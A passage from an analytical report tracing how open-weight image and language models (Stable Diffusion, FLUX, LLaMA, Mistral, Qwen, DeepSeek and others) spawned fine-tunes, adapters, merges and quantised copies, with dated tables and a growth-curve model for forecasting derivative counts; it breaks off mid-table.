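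*Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024) found 87,042 models on the site on 15 December 2023, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 232,164 published there between November 2022 and January 2025. The site grew by roughly 6,500 models a month up to the first count and by nearly 11,000 a month after it. At either rate, it would have taken one to two months to add another 13,000 and pass 100,000, which puts that milestone in early 2024.

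Most of that growth came from adapters. In the first count, 84.4% of the models were LoRAs or a close variant, and 8.0% were checkpoints (complete models that run on their own). In the second, adapters of all kinds made up 94.04% and checkpoints 4.28%. The number of checkpoints rose from about 7,000 to 9,900, while the number of adapters nearly tripled. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, Maier told Goldman that the vast majority of his users were LoRA enthusiasts.

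A fairly small group of 11,632 people made all the models in the 2023 dataset, publishing an average of 7.5 each. The number of derivatives a new base model gets therefore depends heavily on whether these people switch to it.

*Customization under Fire* (2026) repeats a claim from Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, that Civitai trained 868,069 unique LoRAs a month. That is about eighty times the rate at which people published models on the site in 2024. Either users kept almost everything they trained private, or Runpod counted something else, such as each saved stage of a training run. In either case, the figure does not indicate how many derivatives will appear in public.

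Re-uploads from Civitai complicate the counts on other hubs. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies have later creation dates in Hugging Face's records than the originals.

### The releases users passed over

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, the same month Civitai opened. Few people built on it, although it was newer and trained at a higher resolution. Many users blamed the company's decision to filter explicit pictures out of the training data. But Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, so familiar prompts gave different results.

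The new encoder also broke compatibility. The old one represents each token with 768 numbers, and the new one uses 1,024. An adapter that changes how the model processes text has matrices sized for one of these widths, so it doesn't work with the other. Anyone who moved to version 2 had to abandon or retrain their existing adapters, along with add-ons such as ControlNet, which lets a user set a figure's pose. Because the filter and the encoder changed together, we can't tell from this case which of them put people off.

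SDXL, released in July 2023, suggests that incompatibility alone did not keep people from adopting a new model. It too made existing adapters useless, and it needed more memory. But Greenberg describes its improvement in realism and in following prompts as significant, and people rebuilt their adapter collections for it. Some makers developed their SDXL fine-tunes over several numbered versions. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a study of how to trace descent between models, includes two of these series, Juggernaut XL and Animagine XL. Another SDXL fine-tune, Pony Diffusion V6 XL, became a common base for adapters.

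Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out in June 2024 and was smaller than SDXL, with about two billion parameters. It often drew distorted human bodies, and its licence required payment for commercial use. Civitai temporarily refused models based on it while lawyers studied the terms. Stability AI loosened the licence in July, but FLUX.1 came out on 1 August, before the change could have much effect. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October. *Witness Overlap* includes four fine-tunes of the medium-sized version, so some people did use it. The paper's examples were chosen to test a method, so they don't show how many.

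Meanwhile, people kept building on the oldest models. In April 2025, *What Lurks Within?* reported that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most common base for adapters on Civitai. In one month that summer, users of LibLib, another model-sharing site, uploaded 261 new adapters for the same model. In April 2026, *Text to Image*, a directory that copies Hugging Face's figures, showed 2.0 million downloads for SDXL and 1.5 million for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

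The best single explanation for which models succeeded is that users compare a new model with the old one plus everything they have already built for it, and switch when the improvement is worth the rebuilding. This fits all of these cases, but it is easier to apply afterwards than on release day, and a handful of releases cannot rule out other explanations. None of the usual explanations separates the successes from the failures on its own. Hardware needs do not, because people adopted the larger SDXL and passed over the smaller Stable Diffusion 3. Filtered training data may have hurt version 2, but developers disclose too little about other models' training data to check whether the pattern holds.

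### Why FLUX.1-dev had the most children

Black Forest Labs, a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, released the dev version of FLUX.1 on 1 August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Flux.1-dev* page. The model has 12 billion parameters and a non-commercial licence, and users must accept the terms before downloading it. When Laufer and colleagues mapped Hugging Face a year later, more models had been built directly on it than on any other model on the site, even though its size, licence and download condition should have discouraged this.

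Quality is the most obvious reason. In the head-to-head ratings that Greenberg reproduces, people preferred FLUX.1's pictures to those of SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. *Out of the Black Forest* adds that the release met needs that usually required separate products, from high-end commercial quality to a smaller version for local use. The timing also helped, because Stable Diffusion 3 had disappointed many of the same users seven weeks earlier.

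The licence was also less restrictive than its name suggests. Black Forest Labs states on its *FLUX.1 dev* page that people may use the generated images commercially, within the licence's terms. A hobbyist who gives away an adapter and sells pictures made with it may never need a commercial licence for the model, but a company needs one to sell a fine-tuned version.

Quantised copies of FLUX.1-dev take up less memory because they store its 12 billion parameters with fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 24 gigabytes, which is too much for most home graphics cards, but at 4 bits it takes up about 6. By July 2026 there were 72 quantised versions on Hugging Face, according to the page for one of them, labuji's *FLUX.1-dev-gguf*.

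Others merged the dev version of FLUX.1 with schnell, a faster version. *FLUX.1 Merged Models* offers three mixtures, with 10, 4 or 2.5 parts schnell to one part dev. The first needs at least four steps to make a picture, and the others need at least eight. The licences of both original models apply to all three mixtures, so adding the permissively licensed schnell does not lift the restrictions on dev.

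The way Hugging Face counts derivatives probably explains part of FLUX.1-dev's lead. Stable Diffusion's derivatives are spread over several versions and are mostly on Civitai. Many of those on Hugging Face date from years when few uploaders named a parent model, and the company later ran a volunteer drive to fill in the gaps by hand. By the time FLUX.1 came out, training tools often wrote the model card automatically and named the parent in it. Language models are also at a disadvantage in this ranking, because the derivatives of a developer like Qwen are divided among hundreds of base models. FLUX.1-dev was clearly very popular, but its rank doesn't prove that it had more derivatives than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

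It has lasted, too. Almost two years after release, it still had 619,718 downloads in a month.

### Qwen-Image, FLUX 3 and the newest releases

On 4 August 2025, Qwen released the weights of Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter model that is unusually good at drawing legible text (Qwen, 2025). Five days later, Qwen announced that the model worked with a variety of adapters, including one for realistic portraits. About three months after release, a copy of Qwen's Hugging Face page listed 449 derivatives: 387 adapters (86%), 48 fine-tunes and 14 quantised versions.

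There is little sign that Qwen-Image quickly overtook FLUX.1-dev, even though Qwen-Image has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site and found that 1.5%, or about 950, were for Qwen-Image. Another recent model, Z-Image, had 1.4%. These shares understate current interest in the new models because older ones had years longer to collect adapters, but they show how slowly a new base model changes the overall mix.

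Black Forest Labs has since moved towards smaller open models. It released the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 dev on 25 November 2025 and the smaller FLUX.2 klein family on 15 January 2026 (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX.2*, 2025). The dev version again has a non-commercial licence (European Open Source AI Index, *FLUX*). By April, a four-billion-parameter klein model had as many downloads as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

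The "release" of FLUX 3 could refer to any of three dates. Black Forest Labs announced the model on 23 July 2026, but only for early-access customers (*FLUX 3*, 2026). Open weights followed on 15 October for a version with 5.6 billion parameters (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). On 3 December, the company introduced FLUX 3.1 Image, whose weights companies can license and fine-tune on their own data (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). Derivatives made under such private agreements may never appear on a hub. A forecast about "FLUX 3 derivatives" would need to name the model and the date it counts from.

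The October release included much of what volunteers had to build for Stable Diffusion. It came with a base version meant for fine-tuning and three compressed builds, one of which runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. Two popular tools could train adapters for the model from the first day. Some derivatives existed at release because the developer had made them, so the time from release to the first derivative measures outside interest only if it is counted to the first adapter made by someone else.

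Early figures for the newest models are mostly download counts. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 799,000 downloads for a copy of FLUX 3 Image Klein packaged for ComfyUI, a program for running image models at home. The model was 13 days old. A compressed derivative of Qwen-Image 2.1, which its maker labels "uncensored", had 2.18 million downloads.

A repackaged copy of a model can be downloaded far more often than the original. MOSS-Image, another recent open model, had 3.1 million downloads in its ComfyUI packaging and 14,300 on a page run by its developers. The two pages may not hold exactly the same version, and the counts include automated downloads. Even so, a forecaster who looked only at the developers' page would have thought that hardly anyone wanted the model.

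Open video models now get similar numbers of downloads. LTX-2.5, which turns a still image into a video, had 2.23 million on the same day. There seems to be no comparable count of video derivatives, so image models are the nearest reference cases, although video takes more computing power to train on.

### Dates and counts

In the table below, "firm" means a date from the developer or another clear record, or a count made by a stated method. "Weak" means a copied or undated figure, or a judgement based on general reputation.

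| Release | Date | First notable derivatives | Volume reached | Main kind | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | Within weeks | No full count; top adapter base on Civitai in April 2025 | Adapters | Date and rank firm, delay weak |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Unknown | Few | Unknown | Date firm, rest weak |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Within weeks | No full count; 2.0 million downloads shown in April 2026 | Adapters, with several long-running fine-tunes | Date firm, rest weak |
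| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | June and October 2024 | Unknown | Few | Unknown | Dates firm, rest weak |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1 August 2024 | Within weeks | Most direct children on Hugging Face in 2025 | Adapters | Date, rank and kind firm, delay weak |
| Qwen-Image | 4 August 2025 | 5 days | 449 derivatives after about three months | Adapters | Date and delay firm, count weak |
| FLUX.2 dev | 25 November 2025 | Unknown | No count | Unknown | Date firm |
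| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Same day, from the developer | No count; 799,000 downloads of one copy in 13 days | Too early to tell | Date and downloads firm |

Only Qwen-Image has a derivative count from a roughly known time after release, so the table can't yet give a typical number of derivatives after three months. Researchers could calculate that number for every model in the table with a Hugging Face page, using the site's creation dates. The result would miss deleted models and everything published only on Civitai, which is probably most of the record for the Stable Diffusion versions.

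## What followed the open language models, from LLaMA to 2026

The counterpart to Stable Diffusion among language models was LLaMA, which Meta announced six months later, on 24 February 2023. It consisted of four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Since then, the family that most people build on has changed three times, from LLaMA to the models of the French company Mistral AI, back to Meta's, and then to Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the derivatives are on Hugging Face, so the record of them is fuller than for image models, though the early part has gaps.

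### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

The weights leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for them. On 3 March someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, and the files spread through AI communities, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue to share its research despite the leak. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to take down copies of the model, and Hugging Face complied, so some of the earliest derivatives probably left no trace on the hub.

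Hobbyists first had to fit LLaMA onto their own machines. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run it on a laptop with each weight stored in 4 bits. At that precision the smallest model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes instead of 14. Most tools for running language models at home still rely on llama.cpp, whose file format is GGUF.

LLaMA was also awkward to use because it only continued text. It might follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogged about these weeks as they happened, called the lack of instruction training the models' biggest weakness.

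Researchers at Stanford University supplied that training for less than $600 in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. Using some of these as examples, they had text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, generate similar ones until they had 52,000, for which OpenAI charged less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results, which took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost under $100. They announced the model on 13 March, ten days after the leak.

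In a blind test, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. With only 179 comparisons, this result is compatible with a true preference for Alpaca anywhere between about 43% and 58%. The test also used single requests, such as writing an email. Alpaca had learned to answer in the same manner as text-davinci-003, which is easier to copy than knowledge, and Taori and colleagues noticed that it often made up facts, even compared with text-davinci-003.

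Alpaca was not, strictly speaking, a published derivative on that date, because Taori and colleagues had released the data and the recipe but were withholding the weights until they had guidance from Meta. They later closed the public demo because of its hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Neither step could do much to prevent copies, since anyone with LLaMA could repeat the training for about $100.

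Vicuna followed on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a group of university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and posted on a sharing site. Training cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the one with 13 billion. The group kept the price down by renting spare computers that the provider could take back at any time; otherwise the larger version would have cost about $1,000. They published the weights at first only as differences from LLaMA's,

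Δ = θ_Vicuna − θ_LLaMA

so that nobody could use them without already having the base.

LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on a test it called "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, each out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, a ratio of 92%. But the same judge gave the original LLaMA, which could barely follow instructions, an average of 6.4 out of ten. Since even a weak model scored that high, Vicuna's result suggests it had much less than 92% of ChatGPT's ability.

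Derivatives could appear so soon because fine-tuning a model took far less computing than training the original. According to LMSYS, training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took 82,000 processor-hours. Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight processors, or 24 processor-hours, about 3,400 times fewer. Alpaca and Vicuna also got their training examples from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbade using them to develop competitors. A family tree places both under LLaMA, although much of their skill in conversation came from OpenAI's closed models.

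The measured delay before Alpaca depends on the starting date. Alpaca came 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA and 10 days after the weights leaked. The Stanford researchers could have obtained the weights by applying to Meta, so the leak may not have affected their timing. The leak mattered more to hobbyists, whom Meta would have turned away.

### Llama 2, Mistral and the merges of early 2024

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses. The release included chat versions, so outsiders no longer had to do the basic instruction training. Three days later Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, announced FreeWilly2, a fine-tune of the largest Llama 2 model.

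On 24 August, Meta published its own derivative, Code Llama, which it made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code. That is a quarter as much text as the base model was trained on, and no hobbyist could have paid for the training. When a notable derivative comes from the original developer, its release date is weak evidence of how fast outsiders work.

Mistral AI released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the company's own tests, the model beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and a compressed copy ran on an ordinary graphics card. About two weeks later, a team at Hugging Face published Zephyr, a chat model made from Mistral 7B, again with training conversations written by OpenAI's models. In December, Mistral AI released Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has eight sub-networks, called experts, and uses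 two of them for each token. Mixtral therefore has about 47 billion parameters but needs about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter model. By Lambert and Brand's count, 57% of new derivatives that month were based on Mistral's models.

Mistral 7B was also the base for most of the models combined in a wave of merges in early 2024. Its many fine-tunes had the same internal layout, and mergekit, a free program by Charles Goddard, could combine them on a computer without a graphics card. Besides averaging weights, mergekit could stack layers from different models. Goliath 120B, from late 2023, consists of layers from two 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes of Llama 2.

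People who merged models competed for places on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking that averaged scores on six public tests. By January 2024, merges held many of the top places among models of Mistral 7B's size. Part of their gain in scores may have been real, because a merge can combine things its parent models learned separately, but the rest came from contamination and selection.

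Contamination occurs when someone fine-tunes a model on data that includes the test questions or close copies of them, which raises the model's score without improving its ability. A merged model keeps a share of each parent's changes, by the same arithmetic that carried NovelAI's leaked weights through the anime models. If a parent was contaminated, the merged model therefore keeps some of the memorised answers, and its maker may not know. People looked for parents near the top of the ranking, so contaminated models were more likely than clean ones to go into the next round of merges.

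Selection inflates scores even when every model is clean. Suppose 100 merges would each get 70% right on an endless supply of questions, and the test has 1,000 of them. Each score then has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

If the merges' errors were independent, the best of the 100 would on average score about 2.5 standard errors too high, or roughly 73.6%. Merges of the same parents make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. But trying another mixture takes very little work, so one person could test hundreds on the public questions and upload the one that scored highest.

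Hugging Face let users hide merges from the ranking and flagged models that it suspected of contamination. In June 2024 it replaced the six tests with harder ones, and it retired the leaderboard in 2025. It is still unclear how much of the merges' lead came from inflated scores. In any case, the number of merges from early 2024 may be a poor baseline for forecasts, since a public ranking rewarded people for making them.

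Lambert and Brand's shares probably understate the wave, because the count excluded most of these merges, which listed other people's fine-tunes as parents.

### How the lead passed to Qwen

The same monthly counts show who replaced Mistral. Each figure below is a share of the new derivatives published that month.

| Origin of the base model | Earlier share | Share in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
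| Qwen | 1% (January 2024) | 69% |
| Meta | 44% (August 2024, its peak) | 11% |
| China, all developers | 10% (November 2023) | 70% |
| Europe, all developers | 58% (January 2024, its peak) | 4% |

Meta regained the lead with Llama 3, released in April 2024 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, which added a 405-billion-parameter version in July. Its share of derivatives peaked in August. Qwen2.5 came out in September, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and began to take share from both Meta and Mistral. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Qwen's share never fell below about 40%.

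Lambert and Brand also write that Qwen became the main choice as early as June 2024. That date is hard to reconcile with their own account, because they attribute most of June's jump to spam and put Meta in the lead for the second half of the year. The lasting shift to Qwen more likely came some months after Qwen2.5's release.

A Stanford analysis gives some independent support for the overall trend. It found that 63% of new fine-tunes on Hugging Face in September 2025 had Chinese base models, according to The Decoder. The running totals also fit the trend. In its February 2026 post, Hugging Face counted about 27,000 derivatives for Llama and 113,000 for Qwen. The summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put Qwen at 151,448, or 4.7 times Llama's total, which implies about 32,200 for Llama. Between the two counts, Qwen gained roughly 38,000 and Llama roughly 5,000, a ratio of about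 seven to one. Lambert and Brand's shares for February 2026 are 69 to 11, or about six to one, even though they exclude unused models and repackaged copies.

The 69% figure may slightly overstate Qwen's usual share, because it comes from February 2026, the month Qwen3.5 was released. For forecasting an ordinary month, a figure between 40% and 69% is a safer starting point than 69%.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a newsletter article on the data behind the ATOM Report, attributes the success of Chinese open models mainly to their being the most capable ones available. This explains China's success as a whole better than it explains Qwen's. DeepSeek-V3 was the model that put China ahead in users' head-to-head ratings, in December 2024, but DeepSeek has had few derivatives. Qwen accounted for all but about one percentage point of China's 70% share in February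 2026.

Model size explains more of the difference between DeepSeek and Qwen in the number of derivatives. DeepSeek-V3 and its successor R1 each have 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes even at 8 bits per parameter, so few people can afford to fine-tune them. Qwen offered models in sizes to suit almost any computer and replaced the whole range every few months. The Qwen3 generation alone, which began in April 2025, included 66 models.

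Meta moved in the opposite direction that same month. The smaller of the two Llama 4 models it released had 109 billion parameters in total, so people who had been fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got no new model of similar size. In May 2026 no Llama 4 model was among the ten most downloaded in any of Lambert and Brand's seven size classes, while the older Llama 3.1 model led its class with 152 million downloads. Llama 4 also had a poor reputation among users, so size is unlikely to be the only reason it ranked so low.

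Older model families lose popularity slowly, much as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives through the year to March 2026, although Meta released very little in that time.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and gpt-oss

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, 25 days after DeepSeek-V3. R1 is itself a derivative, because DeepSeek made it by further training the base version of V3. The release also included six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained these on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions that R1 had helped to produce. The smaller models learned only by imitating these examples, without the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek had used to teach R1 to reason.

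By 23 May 2026, R1 had 24.8 million downloads, and the 32-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen, had 24.7 million. Counting only R1's downloads would miss at least half of the interest in the release.

The distilled models also make families harder to compare. A fine-tune of the 32-billion-parameter version that names it as the parent counts towards DeepSeek if derivatives are grouped by the parent's publisher, but towards Qwen if they are grouped by the origin of the weights. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) describes distillation and further training as having become routine engineering after R1, helped by the model's MIT licence. Much of that work will be missing from DeepSeek's 6,000 recorded derivatives, because a model trained on R1's outputs can have any parent, or none.

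OpenAI's gpt-oss shows a different gap, between downloads and fine-tunes. OpenAI released the two models, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. (Lambert and Brand write September, but the model card they cite dates from August.) By spring 2026, OpenAI's few open models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined. Yet at the start of 2026, Interconnects described fine-tunes as concentrated in five other families: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google's and DeepSeek's.

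One possible reason is that OpenAI published only the finished reasoning models. People who want to teach a model new behaviour often prefer a version from before the developer trained it to act as an assistant. There was some demand for such a version, because about a week after the release a researcher published a copy of the smaller model that he had trained back towards plain text prediction.

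### Derivatives compared with use

Many people use open models without downloading them. They send requests to a company that runs the model, often through OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many providers and counts the tokens processed. Its figures cover one part of the market, but they measure use more directly than download counts do.

DeepSeek led on this measure while Qwen led in derivative models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026. By then MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that the phone maker Xiaomi released only in December, had 27.2%. In July 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most used models on the service came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, and none were Qwen models.

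Llama shows the same split over time. Its share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while it kept about a tenth of new derivatives. Its actual token share in August may have been above zero, because Lambert and Brand had monthly figures only for the ten most used open models, and a family whose use is spread over many models can drop out of that list.

These differences make sense if people rent large models and modify small ones. DeepSeek had 47% of downloads of tracked models above 250 billion parameters, and Qwen had 44% of downloads of those below 10 billion. Forecasters can therefore expect a very large model to have fewer derivatives than its popularity suggests.

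Raw downloads favour small models too, so the Relative Adoption Metric divides them by the mark that the tenth-ranked model of similar size had reached at the same age. Take MiniMax M2.1, with 229 billion parameters, and the larger Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After seven days they had almost the same number of downloads, but their classes had different marks:

MiniMax M2.1: 93,000 / 22,400 ≈ 4.2

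Kimi K2.5: 100,000 / 61,000 ≈ 1.6

MiniMax M2.1 looked like a stronger launch than Kimi K2.5 after one week, but the order had reversed by day 90. MiniMax M2.1 then had 372,000 downloads against a mark that had risen to about 477,000, for a score of 0.78. Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million against a mark of about 1.1 million, and scored 9.55. A score can also dip and recover, as it did for gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 19.2 after one week to 10.2 after two and was back at 20.3 after six months. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but a forecaster who wants to use early adoption as evidence would do better to wait for the 30-day score, which already put Kimi K2.5 (6.4) ahead of MiniMax M2.1 (1.2).

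The metric corrects for size and age but measures only downloads, so it can make a heavily used model look like a failure. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an online catalogue of open models, lists two large Chinese models from late August 2026 that had similar usage on OpenRouter. Tencent's Hy4 preview processed 1.9 trillion tokens a day there and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash 1.8 trillion, and each reached first place. On Hugging Face, GLM-5.3-Flash had 761,400 downloads and a score of 4.94 after a week, while Hy4 preview had 6,400 downloads and a score of 0.06.

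### American models built on Chinese ones

Companies in the United States began publishing their own versions of large Chinese models soon after R1's release. On 18 February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. In November 2025 the start-up Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a fine-tune of DeepSeek-V3 that Hugging Face described as the leading American open-weight model at the time.

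Some derivative models are never uploaded to a model hub. Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor, began as a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, according to Interconnects. It was available only inside Cursor, so the counts of derivatives don't include it.

In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations published were fine-tunes, quantised copies, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report. In five of those months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters. China's largest releases ranged from 754 billion to 2.78 trillion. The American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

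"Most" refers to the number of models published, which includes many conversions of existing models. The chip makers Nvidia and AMD each added more than 200 models of all sizes in the period. AMD uploaded many very large models in versions adapted to its own chips, but no original base model of that size. A company that converts a Chinese model for its hardware learns nothing about training one and doesn't change what the model can do. The finding is therefore good evidence about where American users of very large open models got their weights, but weaker evidence that American developers could not train their own.

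Permissive licences made the practice easy. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in the period, 81% had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Of the American models that size, 29% had one of those licences, 41% had custom terms and 30% stated no licence. This may not last, as Interconnects' catalogue lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3, both from late summer 2026, under their developers' own licences.

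### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 around 28 July 2026. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it takes up some 1.4 terabytes, far more than any home computer can hold in memory. GGUF copies were still on Hugging Face before the end of the month. People can run such a file by splitting it across several machines, and a mixture-of-experts design helps because each token uses only part of the model.

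Repackaging of this kind has grown much faster than the hub. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of public models on Hugging Face rose by about a fifth, while the number that declared the GGUF format rose by 464%. Volunteers make most of these files, since few of the ten largest families publish official ones. The GGUF copies of Qwen models had about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and over five times as many as Llama's. Any trend in total derivatives that spans 2025 and 2026 therefore mixes growth in development with growth in format conversion.

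Qwen3.8-27B, the August release that set Hugging Face's record for early likes, shows how quickly attention fades. According to 凤凰网, it had over 13,000 likes after one month and nearly 19,000 after not quite three, so it gained fewer than half as many after the first month as during it. Kimi K3 had only about 60 downloads per like, whereas all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small older model used in search, had 5,156 likes even though people and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months.

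American developers returned to small open models that August. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released a day apart, each have about 30 billion parameters and suit local use. By the end of November, Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million. If people chose Qwen for its wide range of usable sizes, these models are a better test of its lead than another very large release would be. No count of their derivatives seems to exist yet.

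### Dates and counts

The labels "firm" and "weak" have the same meaning here as for the image models.

| Release | Date | First notable derivative | Volume reached | Main kind | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | Alpaca, 13 March 2023 (17 days) | No full count | Fine-tunes | Dates firm, kind weak |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | FreeWilly2, 21 July 2023 (3 days) | No full count | Unknown | Dates firm |
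| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | Zephyr, about 10 October 2023 (two weeks) | 17,500 models in one cluster of a partial graph | Fine-tunes and merges | Release date and count firm, rest weak |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 (25 days, same developer) | About 6,000 for all DeepSeek models | Unknown | Dates firm, count weak |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | R1 1776, 18 February 2025 (29 days) | Included in the figure above | Unknown | Dates firm |
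| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Text-prediction version, about 13 August 2025 (8 days) | No count | Unknown | Release date firm, delay weak |
| Kimi K3 | About 28 July 2026 | GGUF copies, by 31 July 2026 (3 days or so) | No count | Too early to tell | Weak |

These are derivatives that people noticed, so the first one may have appeared earlier than the date given. For example, someone had almost certainly uploaded a quantised copy of R1 long before R1 1776. That is also why the delays do not shrink over the years, even though the tools improved. Fine-tuning a 671-billion-parameter model takes a company weeks, while a format conversion takes an afternoon, so a forecast about "the first derivative" should specify the kind of derivative.

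The table includes no Qwen releases because none has a first derivative that stands out. Qwen usually publishes its own chat versions and compressed copies at or near launch, and outsiders add so many more that no single one attracts attention. For these models, it is more useful to count the derivatives created within a fixed time after release, which anyone can do using the creation dates on Hugging Face.

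## Fitting growth curves to derivative counts

A forecaster can compute a running total of a release's derivatives from their creation dates on Hugging Face, fit a curve to the first few months, and extend it to a later date. The forecast's accuracy depends mostly on how much of the growth has already happened.

### S-shaped growth

The ten largest groups of linked models that Laufer and colleagues mapped all grew along S-curves, which are common when something spreads through a network. Plausibly, few people know a base model at first, more try it as examples and tools accumulate, and growth levels off once most interested people have tried it or moved to a newer model. A merge can join two families into one group, so some of these curves may combine several releases.

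The early part of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth, in which the total doubles at regular intervals. The history of Hugging Face as a whole shows how misleading this resemblance can be. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) counted 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, with the number doubling every 22 weeks. The count 22 weeks later was 145,306, only 3% less than double, and the paper presented this as confirmation of the exponential trend.

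The site had 2.96 million models at the end of July 2026, but it would have had about 41 million if the doubling had continued. At the pace 华尔街见闻 reports for the first seven months of 2026, doubling now takes about two years. The 2023 check was a fair test of a forecast five months ahead, but it did not show when growth would slow.

### A formula borrowed from citations

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to describe the whole curve, including the slowdown. They borrowed a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási had developed in 2013 for the citations of scientific papers, which also tend to come in a burst and then tail off. If c(t) is the number of fine-tunes t months after the base model's release, then

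c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. As the months pass, the count therefore rises from 0 towards a ceiling of m(e^λ − 1). The constant m sets the scale. Wang and his co-authors set it to 30 to reflect the number of references in a typical paper. Fine-tunes have no equivalent, so Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1.

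The idea behind the formula is easier to see in the growth rate:

dc/dt = λ(c + m)p(t)

Here p(t) is a level of interest that rises after release and then fades. New fine-tunes arrive faster when there are already many, perhaps because each one makes the base model better known, but this effect weakens as interest fades. Without m, growth could never start from zero.

The other three parameters differ from model to model:

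- λ, the "relative fitness", sets the ceiling. Raising it by 1 makes the ceiling about 2.7 times as high.
- μ, the "immediacy", sets the timing. After e^μ months, Φ has reached 0.5. Despite the name, a larger μ means a later rise.
- σ, the "longevity", sets how far the growth spreads out over time. A larger σ gives a longer tail.

For a model with λ = 6, μ = 1.5 and σ = 1, the curve gives about 6.9 fine-tunes at month 3. Since ln 3 ≈ 1.10, Φ(1.10 − 1.5) = Φ(−0.40) ≈ 0.344, and the count is e^(6 × 0.344) − 1 = e^2.064 − 1 ≈ 6.9. Φ reaches 0.5 at e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 months, when the count is about 19, less than 5% of the ceiling of 402. New fine-tunes arrive fastest around month 10.

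Three months of data therefore cover only the very beginning, and other parameters fit that beginning just as well:

| Months after release | λ = 6, μ = 1.5, σ = 1 | λ = 8, μ = 1.81, σ = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
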